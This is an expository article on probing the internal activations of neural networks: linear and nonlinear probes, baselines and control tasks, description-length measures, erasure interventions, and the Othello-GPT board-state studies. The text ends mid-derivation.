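# Probing neural networks for the rules they have learned but cannot state

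## What a probe is and what its success can show

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, a program runs it on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. People choose the examples and the measure of error, but they do not write the steps that lead from input to output, and they usually cannot tell from the trained weights what those steps are.

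Probing is one way to find out what a neural network has learned. A researcher runs the trained network on many inputs, records the numbers it computes along the way, and trains a second, far smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property from those numbers. The property might be whether a word is a noun or whether a square on a game board is empty. If the probe predicts well, the numbers carry information about the property. This doesn't show that the network uses the information, and much of the dispute about probing is about whether it does.

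### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A network computes in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, which becomes the input of the next layer. The list at one layer for one position in the input is called an activation. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or part of a word. An activation of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so they are points in a space with that many dimensions, but the geometry works the same way. When researchers suspect that a single neuron, or a direction in this space, stands for one thing, they call it a feature.

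Transformers, the design behind most current language models, have a particular arrangement: each layer adds its result to the activation instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out a rescaling operation, as

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attentionₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Here hₖ is the activation after layer k, and h′ₖ is the partial sum after the attention step. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it, an early layer's contribution can persist to the end of the network even if no later layer uses it.

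### Rules that nobody wrote down

Suppose engineers train a network to predict from a photograph of a street whether the pavement is icy, using only photographs and correct answers. In the photographs of icy streets, the pavement tends to shine and passers-by tend to wear winter coats. Each of these is a regularity, a pattern in the training data that the network could use to make its predictions. Training may build either regularity, or a mixture of the two, into the network's weights, although the engineers wrote neither into their code.

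This network cannot state what it has learned because it has no language and outputs only a number. It can still carry information about streets without language. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat, a very simple system that plausibly represents the current temperature without containing any sentences.

A language model can describe its own workings fluently, but it may leave out the rule it follows or describe a different one. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, to sort short strings of words by simple rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". On ten types of rule, the model sorted more than 90 percent of new strings correctly, including strings that the researchers had altered to trip it up. When they asked it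 to put the rule into words, it never produced a description that matched its behaviour in 200 trials. In a separate test, where the models saw examples in the prompt and had no extra training, GPT-4 described the rule correctly 72 percent of the time and GPT-3 only 7 percent. Both models are now old, and the gap between them suggests that this failure is not a fixed property of language models. Researchers still have to check a model's description against independent evidence.

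### The probe itself

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the linear probe the form it still has:

ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

The activation is h. The weight table W has one row for each possible answer, b adds a constant to each answer's score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For a yes-or-no property, a single row w is enough, and the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)). To predict a quantity such as a date, the researcher drops the softmax and uses the weighted sum as the answer. Training adjusts only W and b, not the network. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, which measure the temperature in many places without changing it.

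A nonlinear probe puts one or more extra layers between the activation and the answer. It can recover a property that no weighted sum would reveal, but it can also do a lot of computation itself, in which case its success may reflect the probe more than the network. Researchers need to score both linear and nonlinear probes on examples held out from training, because a probe with enough weights can memorise its training examples.

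Suppose one layer of the ice network has only two numbers. The first, h₁, tracks how shiny the pavement is, and the second, h₂, tracks whether people in the picture wear coats. A researcher trains a probe for coats on four photographs, and training settles on w = (0, 10) and b = −5.

| Photograph | h₁ | h₂ | w·h + b | Probability of coats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coats, shiny pavement | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3 | 95% |
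| Coats, dull pavement | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3 | 95% |
| No coats, shiny pavement | 0.9 | 0.2 | −3 | 5% |
| No coats, dull pavement | 0.1 | 0.2 | −3 | 5% |
| Held out: coats, shiny pavement | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 73% |

The probe classifies the held-out photograph correctly. Its boundary on the sheet of paper is a horizontal line at h₂ = 0.5, with coats above and no coats below. This result depended partly on the choice of photographs. If the researcher had used only the typical ones, where coats appear with shiny pavements and no coats with dull ones, a probe could have scored perfectly from h₁ alone, by detecting shine instead of coats.

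### From brain scans to word vectors

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace probing to neuroscience in the early 2000s, when researchers began to train classifiers on brain scans to tell what a person was looking at. Earlier analyses had averaged activity over a whole brain region. A classifier could use information lost in that average, because it worked from the pattern across voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain.

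In the same field, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue in *Decoding the Brain* against what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if a classifier can decode something from brain activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. In their best example, classifiers decode the tilt of a striped pattern from scans of the primary visual cortex, where cells do code for tilt. But the scans' voxels are too coarse to resolve the columns in which those cells sit. The classifier must be relying on something else, perhaps responses to the edges of the picture, though nobody is sure what. So even when the brain does represent a property, a classifier may decode it from a different signal.

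According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the first probing studies of artificial systems were perhaps two papers from 2015. Both studied word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the contexts in which it occurs. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers to predict part of speech, case, gender, number and tense across seven languages. He chose linear classifiers partly because they show how the vectors are arranged. A linear classifier gives each class a single region without dents or holes, so high accuracy means that the nouns, for example, sit together. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, used the vectors of country names to predict facts such as fertility rates and membership of organisations. They held out whole countries, so the model had to predict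 every attribute of a country it had not seen in training.

Alain and Bengio brought the method to image recognition a year later and called their classifiers "probes". In a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, a probe on the input image was wrong 99 percent of the time. The error rate fell almost steadily with depth, to 31 percent at the last layer they tested.

### Four claims of increasing strength

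A good probe score can support several conclusions, and they need different evidence.

1. The property is decodable: a probe predicts it from activations on held-out data.
2. The property is decodable beyond simple baselines: the probe does better than crude features of the input, or the probe's own capacity to learn, would allow.
3. The network uses the property: changing it inside the network changes the output as its meaning predicts.
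4. The network uses the property in the way a proposed rule predicts, on new inputs and under new internal changes.

Successfully decoding a property from a layer's activations shows little by itself. A layer computes its activations from the input, so they cannot contain more information about the property than the input does (the data-processing inequality). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore decode the grammar from the text without using the network. Ivanova and colleagues report that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", because objects can be decoded from the retina even though it does not recognise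 them.

A layer can change the form of the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same photograph shown as a dump of computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to get away. This is the argument for linear probes, which test whether a property is available in a form that a simple later step could use. But Ivanova and colleagues point out that most steps between layers are themselves nonlinear, so a network may well use information that a linear probe misses.

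A probe can score well without revealing much about the network, and baselines address part of this problem. Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. Answering requires a floor, the score reachable from simple features of the input, and the headroom, the gap between the floor and the best possible score. In the country study, always guessing the more common answer to yes-or-no questions gave 86 percent accuracy, the word vectors gave 90, and a model with the true facts as its input gave 96. The word vectors therefore gained four points out of a ten-point headroom. Untrained networks are another useful baseline. Alain and Bengio put probes on a network for recognising handwritten digits before any training, and its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8 percent to 2. Another check, called a control task, is to train the same probe on randomly assigned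 labels to see how much it can learn by itself.

A property can pass all these checks and still be a stand-in for another. Gupta and colleagues found that their model predicted countries' telephone calling codes well, with ranks off by about 12 percent of the list, against 27 percent for the baseline. The vectors contain information about location, and calling codes follow location. Codes beginning with 2 are in Africa, and those beginning with 4 are in western and northern Europe. Location therefore helps predict Kenya's code, even though the way people write about Kenya would not seem to reveal it. The model did worse than the baseline on the numeric country codes of an international standard, which run roughly in alphabetical order.

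### What an intervention adds

Word vectors produce no behaviour on their own, so we can't ask whether they "use" calling codes, but we can ask whether a working network uses the information a probe finds in it. Suppose the coat probe for the ice network is right on 94 percent of a thousand held-out photographs, half of which show coats. A classifier given only average brightness and colour is right 65 percent of the time, and a probe trained on random labels 50 percent. Suppose also that the network answers "icy" mostly when people wear coats. These results would suggest that the network infers ice from clothing.

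The last step of the network, however, computes the score 10h₁ − 4 and outputs "icy" when the score is above zero. For the held-out photograph in the table, the score is 10 × 0.7 − 4 = 3. Changing h₂ from 0.6 to 0.1 before this step lowers the probe's probability of coats from 73 percent to 2 percent but leaves the network's score at 3. Changing h₁ from 0.7 to 0.2 instead lowers the score to −2 and flips the answer to "dry". The probe can therefore decode coats well above the baselines even though the network does not use them. Coats are a proxy, meaning a quantity that tracks the network's behaviour on the data at hand but not elsewhere. Someone who thought the network relied on coats would expect mistakes on cold, dry days, but the mistakes will occur when it rains.

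An intervention changes an activation partway through a run and lets the rest of the network continue from the changed value. The researcher can remove a direction or component (ablation), push the activation along a direction by adding a multiple of it, h + αw, or copy in part of an activation from a run on another input (interchange). This tests whether the network uses a property because the researcher can predict the result in advance from what the property means. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, includes a similar requirement in a philosophical account of representation. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to find their way, so on this account the map represents streets and not ink.

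Interventions can mislead whether or not they change the network's output. If the output stays the same, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warn. If the output changes, the direction may have carried more than the property it was thought to represent, or the new activation may be unlike anything the network normally produces. An effect also doesn't show which layer processes the information. Ivanova and colleagues note that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer will do damage even if the network processes it several layers later.

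### Rules and their rivals

A rule is a function from named variables to the network's output, and it must predict what the network does on inputs and internal changes that nobody used to find it. For example, the rule "icy exactly when h₁ is above 0.4" predicts that 0.45 gives "icy" and 0.35 gives "dry", whatever the value of h₂. Showing that a network uses a property is not enough to establish such a rule. Suppose another network uses shine only when the picture is dark. Lowering h₁ in a night photograph still turns "icy" into "dry", so this network does use shine. But the rule is wrong for this network, because h₁ would not affect the answer for a bright photograph taken at noon.

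No finite set of inputs can rule out every rival rule. Sherburn and colleagues give the example of a model that seems to follow the rule "contains the word 'lizard'". It might instead be following "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and no ordinary test would show the difference because "zyrpluk" is an invented word. They therefore counted the simple rule as the model's own if it predicted at least about 90 percent of the model's answers on kinds of altered input absent from training. Access to the inside of a network allows a harder test, because a researcher can set an internal variable to combinations that ordinary inputs rarely produce. The researcher must still supply the candidates, since, as Belinkov observes, a probe can test only for a property that somebody has already thought to name.

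## How grammar probes in language models are tested

Annotators have marked the parts of sentences by hand in large collections of text, using categories from linguistics. These collections gave researchers ready-made labels for probes, and many of the standard tests of a probe come from arguments about grammar. The early studies mostly examined ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018 that compute an activation for each word using the rest of the sentence as context. Both models are now obsolete and their scores are only of historical interest, but researchers still apply the tests to newer models.

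### Trees in the activations

The sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has no food. A dependency tree shows this with a line, called an edge, between each word and the word it depends on. In this tree, "chef" is one edge away from "was", while "store" is four edges away, even though "store" and "was" are next to each other in the sentence.

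Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for such trees in the distances between activations. Their structural probe is a single table of weights, B, which defines a squared distance between any two words i and j:

d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

The probe calculates the distance between two words by subtracting one word's activation from the other's, multiplying the result by the matrix B, squaring each of the resulting numbers and adding up the squares. Training adjusts B to bring this distance as close as possible to the number of edges between the two words in the parse tree, across all pairs of words in sentences that linguists have already parsed. To draw the tree of a new sentence, a program picks the links that connect all its words with the smallest total distance.

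In the sentence "Dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb. Suppose the activations are (1, 0, 5) for "dogs", (0, 0, 2) for "chase" and (0, 1, 4) for "cats", and that training has produced a B that keeps the first two numbers and discards the third.

| Pair | Edges in the tree | Squared distance without B | Squared distance with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 5 | 1 |
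| dogs, cats | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Without B, "dogs" and "cats" are the closest pair, perhaps because the third number indicates whether a word names an animal, so the program would wrongly link them. Applying B makes the distances match the tree exactly. Squaring the distances helps because each edge can have its own direction, at right angles to the others, and the squares then add up along a path by Pythagoras's theorem.

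On newspaper sentences, the probe placed 82.5 percent of edges correctly from the best layer of the larger BERT model and 77.0 percent from ELMo. Linking every word to its neighbour gets 48.9 percent. The probe did no better when B produced more than 64 or 128 numbers from the thousand or so in the activation. Hewitt and Manning took these results as evidence that whole trees are present in the geometry of the activations. The accompanying blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, is more cautious, saying that any such study can answer only whether a model encodes something "in a manner extractable by my probe".

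### Untrained networks and random labels

Hewitt and Manning used an untrained encoder as one of their baselines. They passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through a layer with random weights and trained the same probe on the output. The probe placed 59.8 percent of edges correctly. Random weights contain no grammar, but they mix the vectors of nearby words, and a probe can learn to use that mixture. ELMo's score of 77.0 percent should therefore be compared with 59.8 percent rather than zero.

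Researchers still use this baseline, but Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) point out in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* that a random layer differs from a trained one in many ways, so the gap in scores doesn't show which difference matters. In image networks, they copied one property of the trained weights at a time into a random layer and measured the effect of each.

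The probe may also learn the tags itself. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify a word can memorise its tag. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might become a preposition and "quickly" a noun. Each word kept the same tag in every sentence. They then trained a fresh copy of the probe on these tags. Nothing in English grammar predicts the random tags, so the probe can only succeed by memorising them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

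| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 97.3 percent on real tags, a tenth of a point above the linear one. But it could also learn an arbitrary tag for almost every word, so its score is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, a nonlinear probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0) than on the real one (92.3). Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

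Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe's accuracy was 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer, lower than on the first and barely higher than the 96.3 percent it reached on an untrained encoder. But its selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained encoder. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe that does well there must rely on something else.

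There are good objections to using selectivity as a score. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that the ideal solver of a control task is a look-up table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74 percent of the random tags right, even though other checks had marked it as the most selective of those compared. The paper questions whether random labels isolate the probe's own contribution, because the labels depend on the word and activations carry the word's identity.

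A control task rules out only the shortcut it was designed to detect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will rescue a task when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore used two controls. The first gave all states at the same position the same random label, and the second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control.

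### Counting the effort

A probe's score at the end of training also doesn't show how difficult that score was to reach. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difficulty in bits, using a thought experiment. Alice and Bob both have the activations for a text, but only Alice has the part-of-speech tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe that gives a tag probability p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits. That is 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9, one bit at 0.5 and 6.6 bits at 0.01. Without a probe, sending one of 45 possible tags takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.

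Bob has no probe at the start, so the cost of producing one has to count too. In the simpler of two versions, Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the tags at full price. Both of them train the same probe on those tags, and she uses it to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on, with each block roughly as large as all the previous ones together. With t₁ tags in the first block, K possible tags and pᵢ for the probe trained on the first i blocks, the total is

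L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(tags in block i + 1, given their activations)

If the activations are well organised for the task, the probe finds the pattern from a few examples, and Alice can send nearly all the text using few bits. She keeps needing extra bits for new words if the probe has to memorise the vocabulary.

Description length separated real tags from random ones when accuracy did not. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 percent) than on real ones (93.7 percent), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones only 173. On the first contextual layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits, 53 times fewer than without a probe, while the random tags took 515, only ten times fewer. Of the ten probe sizes Voita and Titov tried on the word vectors, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none gave the random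 tags a shorter code. Description length also showed a wider gap than accuracy between trained and untrained versions of ELMo. On another part-of-speech dataset, the trained version reached 97.8 percent accuracy and the untrained one 95.7, while their code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

### Nonsense sentences

A probe can pass all these tests and still find the right tree by using the meanings of words instead of grammar. In "Dogs chase cats", for example, the meanings of the words strongly suggest which of them belong together. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed such clues in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*. They trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences in which invented words, with normal English endings, replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Readers can follow the grammar of such sentences without knowing what the invented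 words mean, as they do in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". Each nonsense sentence had the same tree as the original, so a probe that relied on grammar alone should have done equally well on both.

Every probe did worse. A variant of the structural probe that learns to get the whole tree right lost an average of 15.4 points of accuracy across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT), though on BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. The structural probe itself is scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances. On that score, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to its neighbour.

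These drops show that the probes relied partly on meaning. They don't show that BERT lacks grammar, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell decline to draw that conclusion. A probe trained on nonsense sentences might have found the trees, but the researchers didn't have enough invented words to train one. The models had also been trained on ordinary text, so their activations for nonsense may be unusual in ways that have little to do with syntax.

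They add that the task is easier than it looks, because a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if the edges have no direction or label, and some of these are far more common than others. With directions and labels, there are more than a billion. The Polar Probe, which *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies alongside the structural probe, predicts both directions and labels. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses the original structural probe, training one on every layer of current language models.

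### Information that is easy to use

Pimentel and colleagues proved that BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, which calls the whole practice of probing for grammar into question. They assumed only that every sentence gets different activations, so that someone could in principle work out the sentence from them. On this view, a probe that extracts grammar is no different from one that learns it. A probe's score only sets a lower limit on the information present, and the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex.

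They argue that researchers can still measure how much a word's context adds to the word itself. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, in eleven languages. For the labels on dependency edges, BERT was ahead in all eleven, with the largest gain, 12 percent, in English. For parts of speech, it was ahead in only five, and the estimated gain in the other six was slightly negative. A gain in information, in the strict sense, cannot be negative, but the estimates were because real probes learn from limited data and can use some activations more easily than others.

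The reply relies on that difference in ease. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the answer is "yes" when they match. The two numbers determine the answer, but a linear probe can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half. If a layer then multiplies the two numbers, the product is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and a linear probe can predict the answer perfectly. The layer has added no information in Pimentel and colleagues' sense, but it has made one bit usable by a linear probe.

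*Conditional probing* (2021) adopts a definition along these lines. For a chosen family of probes V, the usable information in an activation R about a property Y is

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Here H_V(Y) is the average number of bits per label that the best probe in the family needs without the activation, and H_V(Y | R) is the number it needs with it. Computation can increase the difference between them, so it makes sense to ask which layer has the largest difference, though the answer depends on the choice of V. Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommended studying ease of extraction but did not offer a measure of it. The paper also gives a way to discount what a baseline, such as the word's identity, already explains. The researcher trains one probe on the activation and the baseline together and another on the baseline alone, then reports the difference.

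Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the procedure with an encoding probe, which predicts the activation from the properties. They give a linear model everything they have measured about a word, including its part of speech, its place in the tree and its fastText vector, and record the share of variation in BERT's activations that the model fails to explain. Then they leave out one group of properties and see how much that share grows. If a property only repeats information carried by another, leaving it out barely increases the unexplained share as long as the other is still included.

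Leaving out the word vectors reduced the explained variation in BERT's activations more than leaving out the grammatical properties did, but both reductions were real. This is evidence against the idea that grammar is decodable from BERT only because it follows from vocabulary. The method can also show that an easily decoded property explains little of the variation in the activations. In a speech model that the researchers had further trained to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, but those sounds explained almost none of the variation there. A small share of the variation may still strongly affect the output, and Shen and colleagues note that their method cannot establish causes. The comparison also depends on how richly the researcher describes each property.

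### Erasing a property

None of these measurements shows that a network uses what a probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues found that networks can encode linguistic properties they do not need for their task.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by erasing properties from BERT and checking whether it could still predict words. Their tool, iterative nullspace projection, starts with an ordinary linear probe for the property, such as part of speech. It then removes from every activation the directions that the probe relied on. For a probe with a single row of weights w, the new activation is

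h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

which makes w·h′ zero, so this probe can no longer tell any two words apart. A new probe may still succeed by using other directions, so the procedure trains one, removes its directions too, and repeats until a linear probe does no better than always guessing the commonest answer. The researchers then let BERT finish its prediction from what is left. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

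With nothing removed from its activations, which have 768 numbers, BERT-base predicted 94 percent of words correctly. The score is so high because the input included the word to be predicted.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after erasing | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
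| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The clearest contrast is between parts of speech and phrase boundaries. Probes decoded both well, but erasing parts of speech hurt BERT's performance far more than removing random directions did, while erasing phrase boundaries did no damage. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage, although six is a small sample. The result for dependency labels is weaker than it looks, because erasing them removed 738 of 768 directions, which leaves very little information of any kind. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, erasing the labels and removing random directions gave exactly the same score.

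Erasure can also remove more than its target. In the ice network, the probe for coats had the weights (0, 10), so the first round sets h₂ to zero and leaves h₁, the number for shine, alone. If the photographs are balanced, the procedure stops there and the network's answers stay the same. But if coats and shiny pavements always appear together in the photographs, the second probe will detect coats from h₁, and the procedure will erase h₁ too. The network will then answer "dry" to everything, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that it had relied on coats. Elazar and colleagues checked for this problem by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its last step. For parts of speech, this returned accuracy to nearly its original level or higher. For dependency labels, accuracy rose only to 74 percent, which suggests that the erasure had also removed other information.

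Newer methods remove far less from the model's activations. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that blocks every linear probe in one step while changing the activations as little as possible. In its tests on BERT, erasing parts of speech affected word prediction mildly up to layer 8 and most at layer 11, even though linear probes for part of speech do best in earlier layers. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the control of removing random directions and measured how well BERT predicted hidden words, which it normally gets right 57 percent of the time. Removing as many random directions as the older procedure needs lowered this to below 10 percent in two comparisons. With the newer methods, random removal lowered accuracy by less than one point, while erasing the real properties lowered it to between 34 and 50 percent. Erasing real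 properties therefore still did damage, but less than the older results implied.

### Too little or too much

An intervention can also remove too little. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that when Elazar and colleagues erased a property from one layer, linear probes could often decode it from a later one. This erasure blocks only linear probes, and the next layers are nonlinear, so they can turn what remains back into linear form. Removing a single direction is even less thorough. The start of a phrase is a yes-or-no property, but the procedure needed 18 rounds to erase it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this objection in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

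A more powerful intervention leaves less behind, but it is also more likely to damage something else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby and colleagues treat this as a trade-off and give each side a number between 0 and 1. Completeness, C, measures how fully the intervention changes the target property. Selectivity, S, measures how little it disturbs other properties, so the word has a different meaning here from the one Hewitt and Liang gave it. Reliability combines them:

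R = 2CS / (C + S)

An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its completeness is 0, so its reliability is also 0. One that changes the target almost fully (C = 0.9) but also disturbs much else (S = 0.3) has a reliability of 0.45. The formula penalises imbalance because a weakness on either side makes the result hard to interpret. An interchange at least replaces the property with a value the network computed on another sentence.

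### Singular and plural

Grammatical number makes a good test case because it visibly affects the verb. English speakers write "the men in the park are" but "the man in the park is". In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri and colleagues observe that in most earlier studies, researchers had found encodings of number without asking whether the model used them. They tried to find the encodings that BERT uses to choose the verb.

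Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied the same question in newer models, mainly Pythia-70M, a small model built for research. They trained sparse autoencoders on it, which are separate networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Some features were active on plural nouns, others on plural subjects, and others where the model was about to produce a plural verb. When the researchers removed the plural features from a plural subject, the model switched to a singular verb, and when they added them to a singular subject, it switched to a plural verb. Intervening on the singular features worked less well.

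This asymmetry suggests that the model's rule is to mark plurals and treat singular as the default, instead of storing two opposite values. If so, removing the plural mark should be enough to produce "is", without adding a singular one, and that is roughly what happened. Solinsky and Pakhomov obtained similar results in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. They also found features on plural nouns that a probe for number could have used just as well, but changing those features had no effect on the verb.

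## The board state inside a network trained on Othello moves

Grammar probes depend on trees that linguists draw by hand, and some choices in those trees are conventions. A board game avoids this problem because a short program can work out the exact position after any sequence of moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent world representations*, therefore looked for a representation of the board inside a network trained on Othello moves. Their network has become a standard test case for probing, and researchers were still publishing new analyses of it in November 2026.

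In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, along a row, column or diagonal. The trapped discs change colour. A player who can't trap anything misses a turn.

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers, 25 million weights and activations of 512 numbers. Its input is a list of moves, written with 60 tokens, one for each square except the four central ones. Li and colleagues trained it only to predict the next move. They gave it no board, colours or rules, and the tokens don't show that C4 and C5 are neighbours. One version learned from about 112,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves.

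The version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first in 0.01 percent of positions, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another one only on games that did not begin with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent.

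### Decoding the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the probes' error rate at each network's best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes did far better on the trained networks, and their own capacity to learn can't explain this, because the same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT encodes the board in a nonlinear form.

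### Editing one square

Suppose Black opens at C5, where the letter gives the row and the number gives the column. The white disc on D5 is now between the new disc and the black disc on E5, so the white disc turns black.

| Row | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|
| C | empty | black |
| D | black | black |
| E | white | black |

White can now play C4, C6 or E6. If the disc on D5 were white, C6 would trap nothing, but B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. So if the network uses the board that the probe decodes, changing D5 to white inside the network should remove C6 from its predictions and add B5, D3 and F5.

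Li and colleagues made such changes by running the training of the probe in reverse. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activation x in small steps until the probe reported the board they wanted, B′:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's output, L measures how far that output is from B′, and α sets the step size. They edited the activation at the most recent move, beginning at layer 4, and repeated the edit after each later layer. A single edit would probably have failed, because later layers also use unedited activations from earlier moves.

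To score an edit, they took the network's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Over a thousand positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In a second thousand, the edited boards were ones that legal play can never reach. The D5 example is one of these, because Black's first move always flips a disc. On these boards, editing cut the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses its internal board state, since it can't have stored answers for positions that never occurred in training.

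### Why "mine" and "theirs" worked

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a simpler description of the same board. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6 percent accuracy at its best layer. With black and white labels, a linear probe reached 75.0 percent and a nonlinear probe reached 98.7 percent.

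The reason is that a disc's colour depends on two things at once. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. This is the same matching problem that defeated a linear probe in the section on grammar, and a little algebra shows why. If the network encodes m and t along separate directions, a linear probe for colour can only compute

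score = a·m + b·t + c

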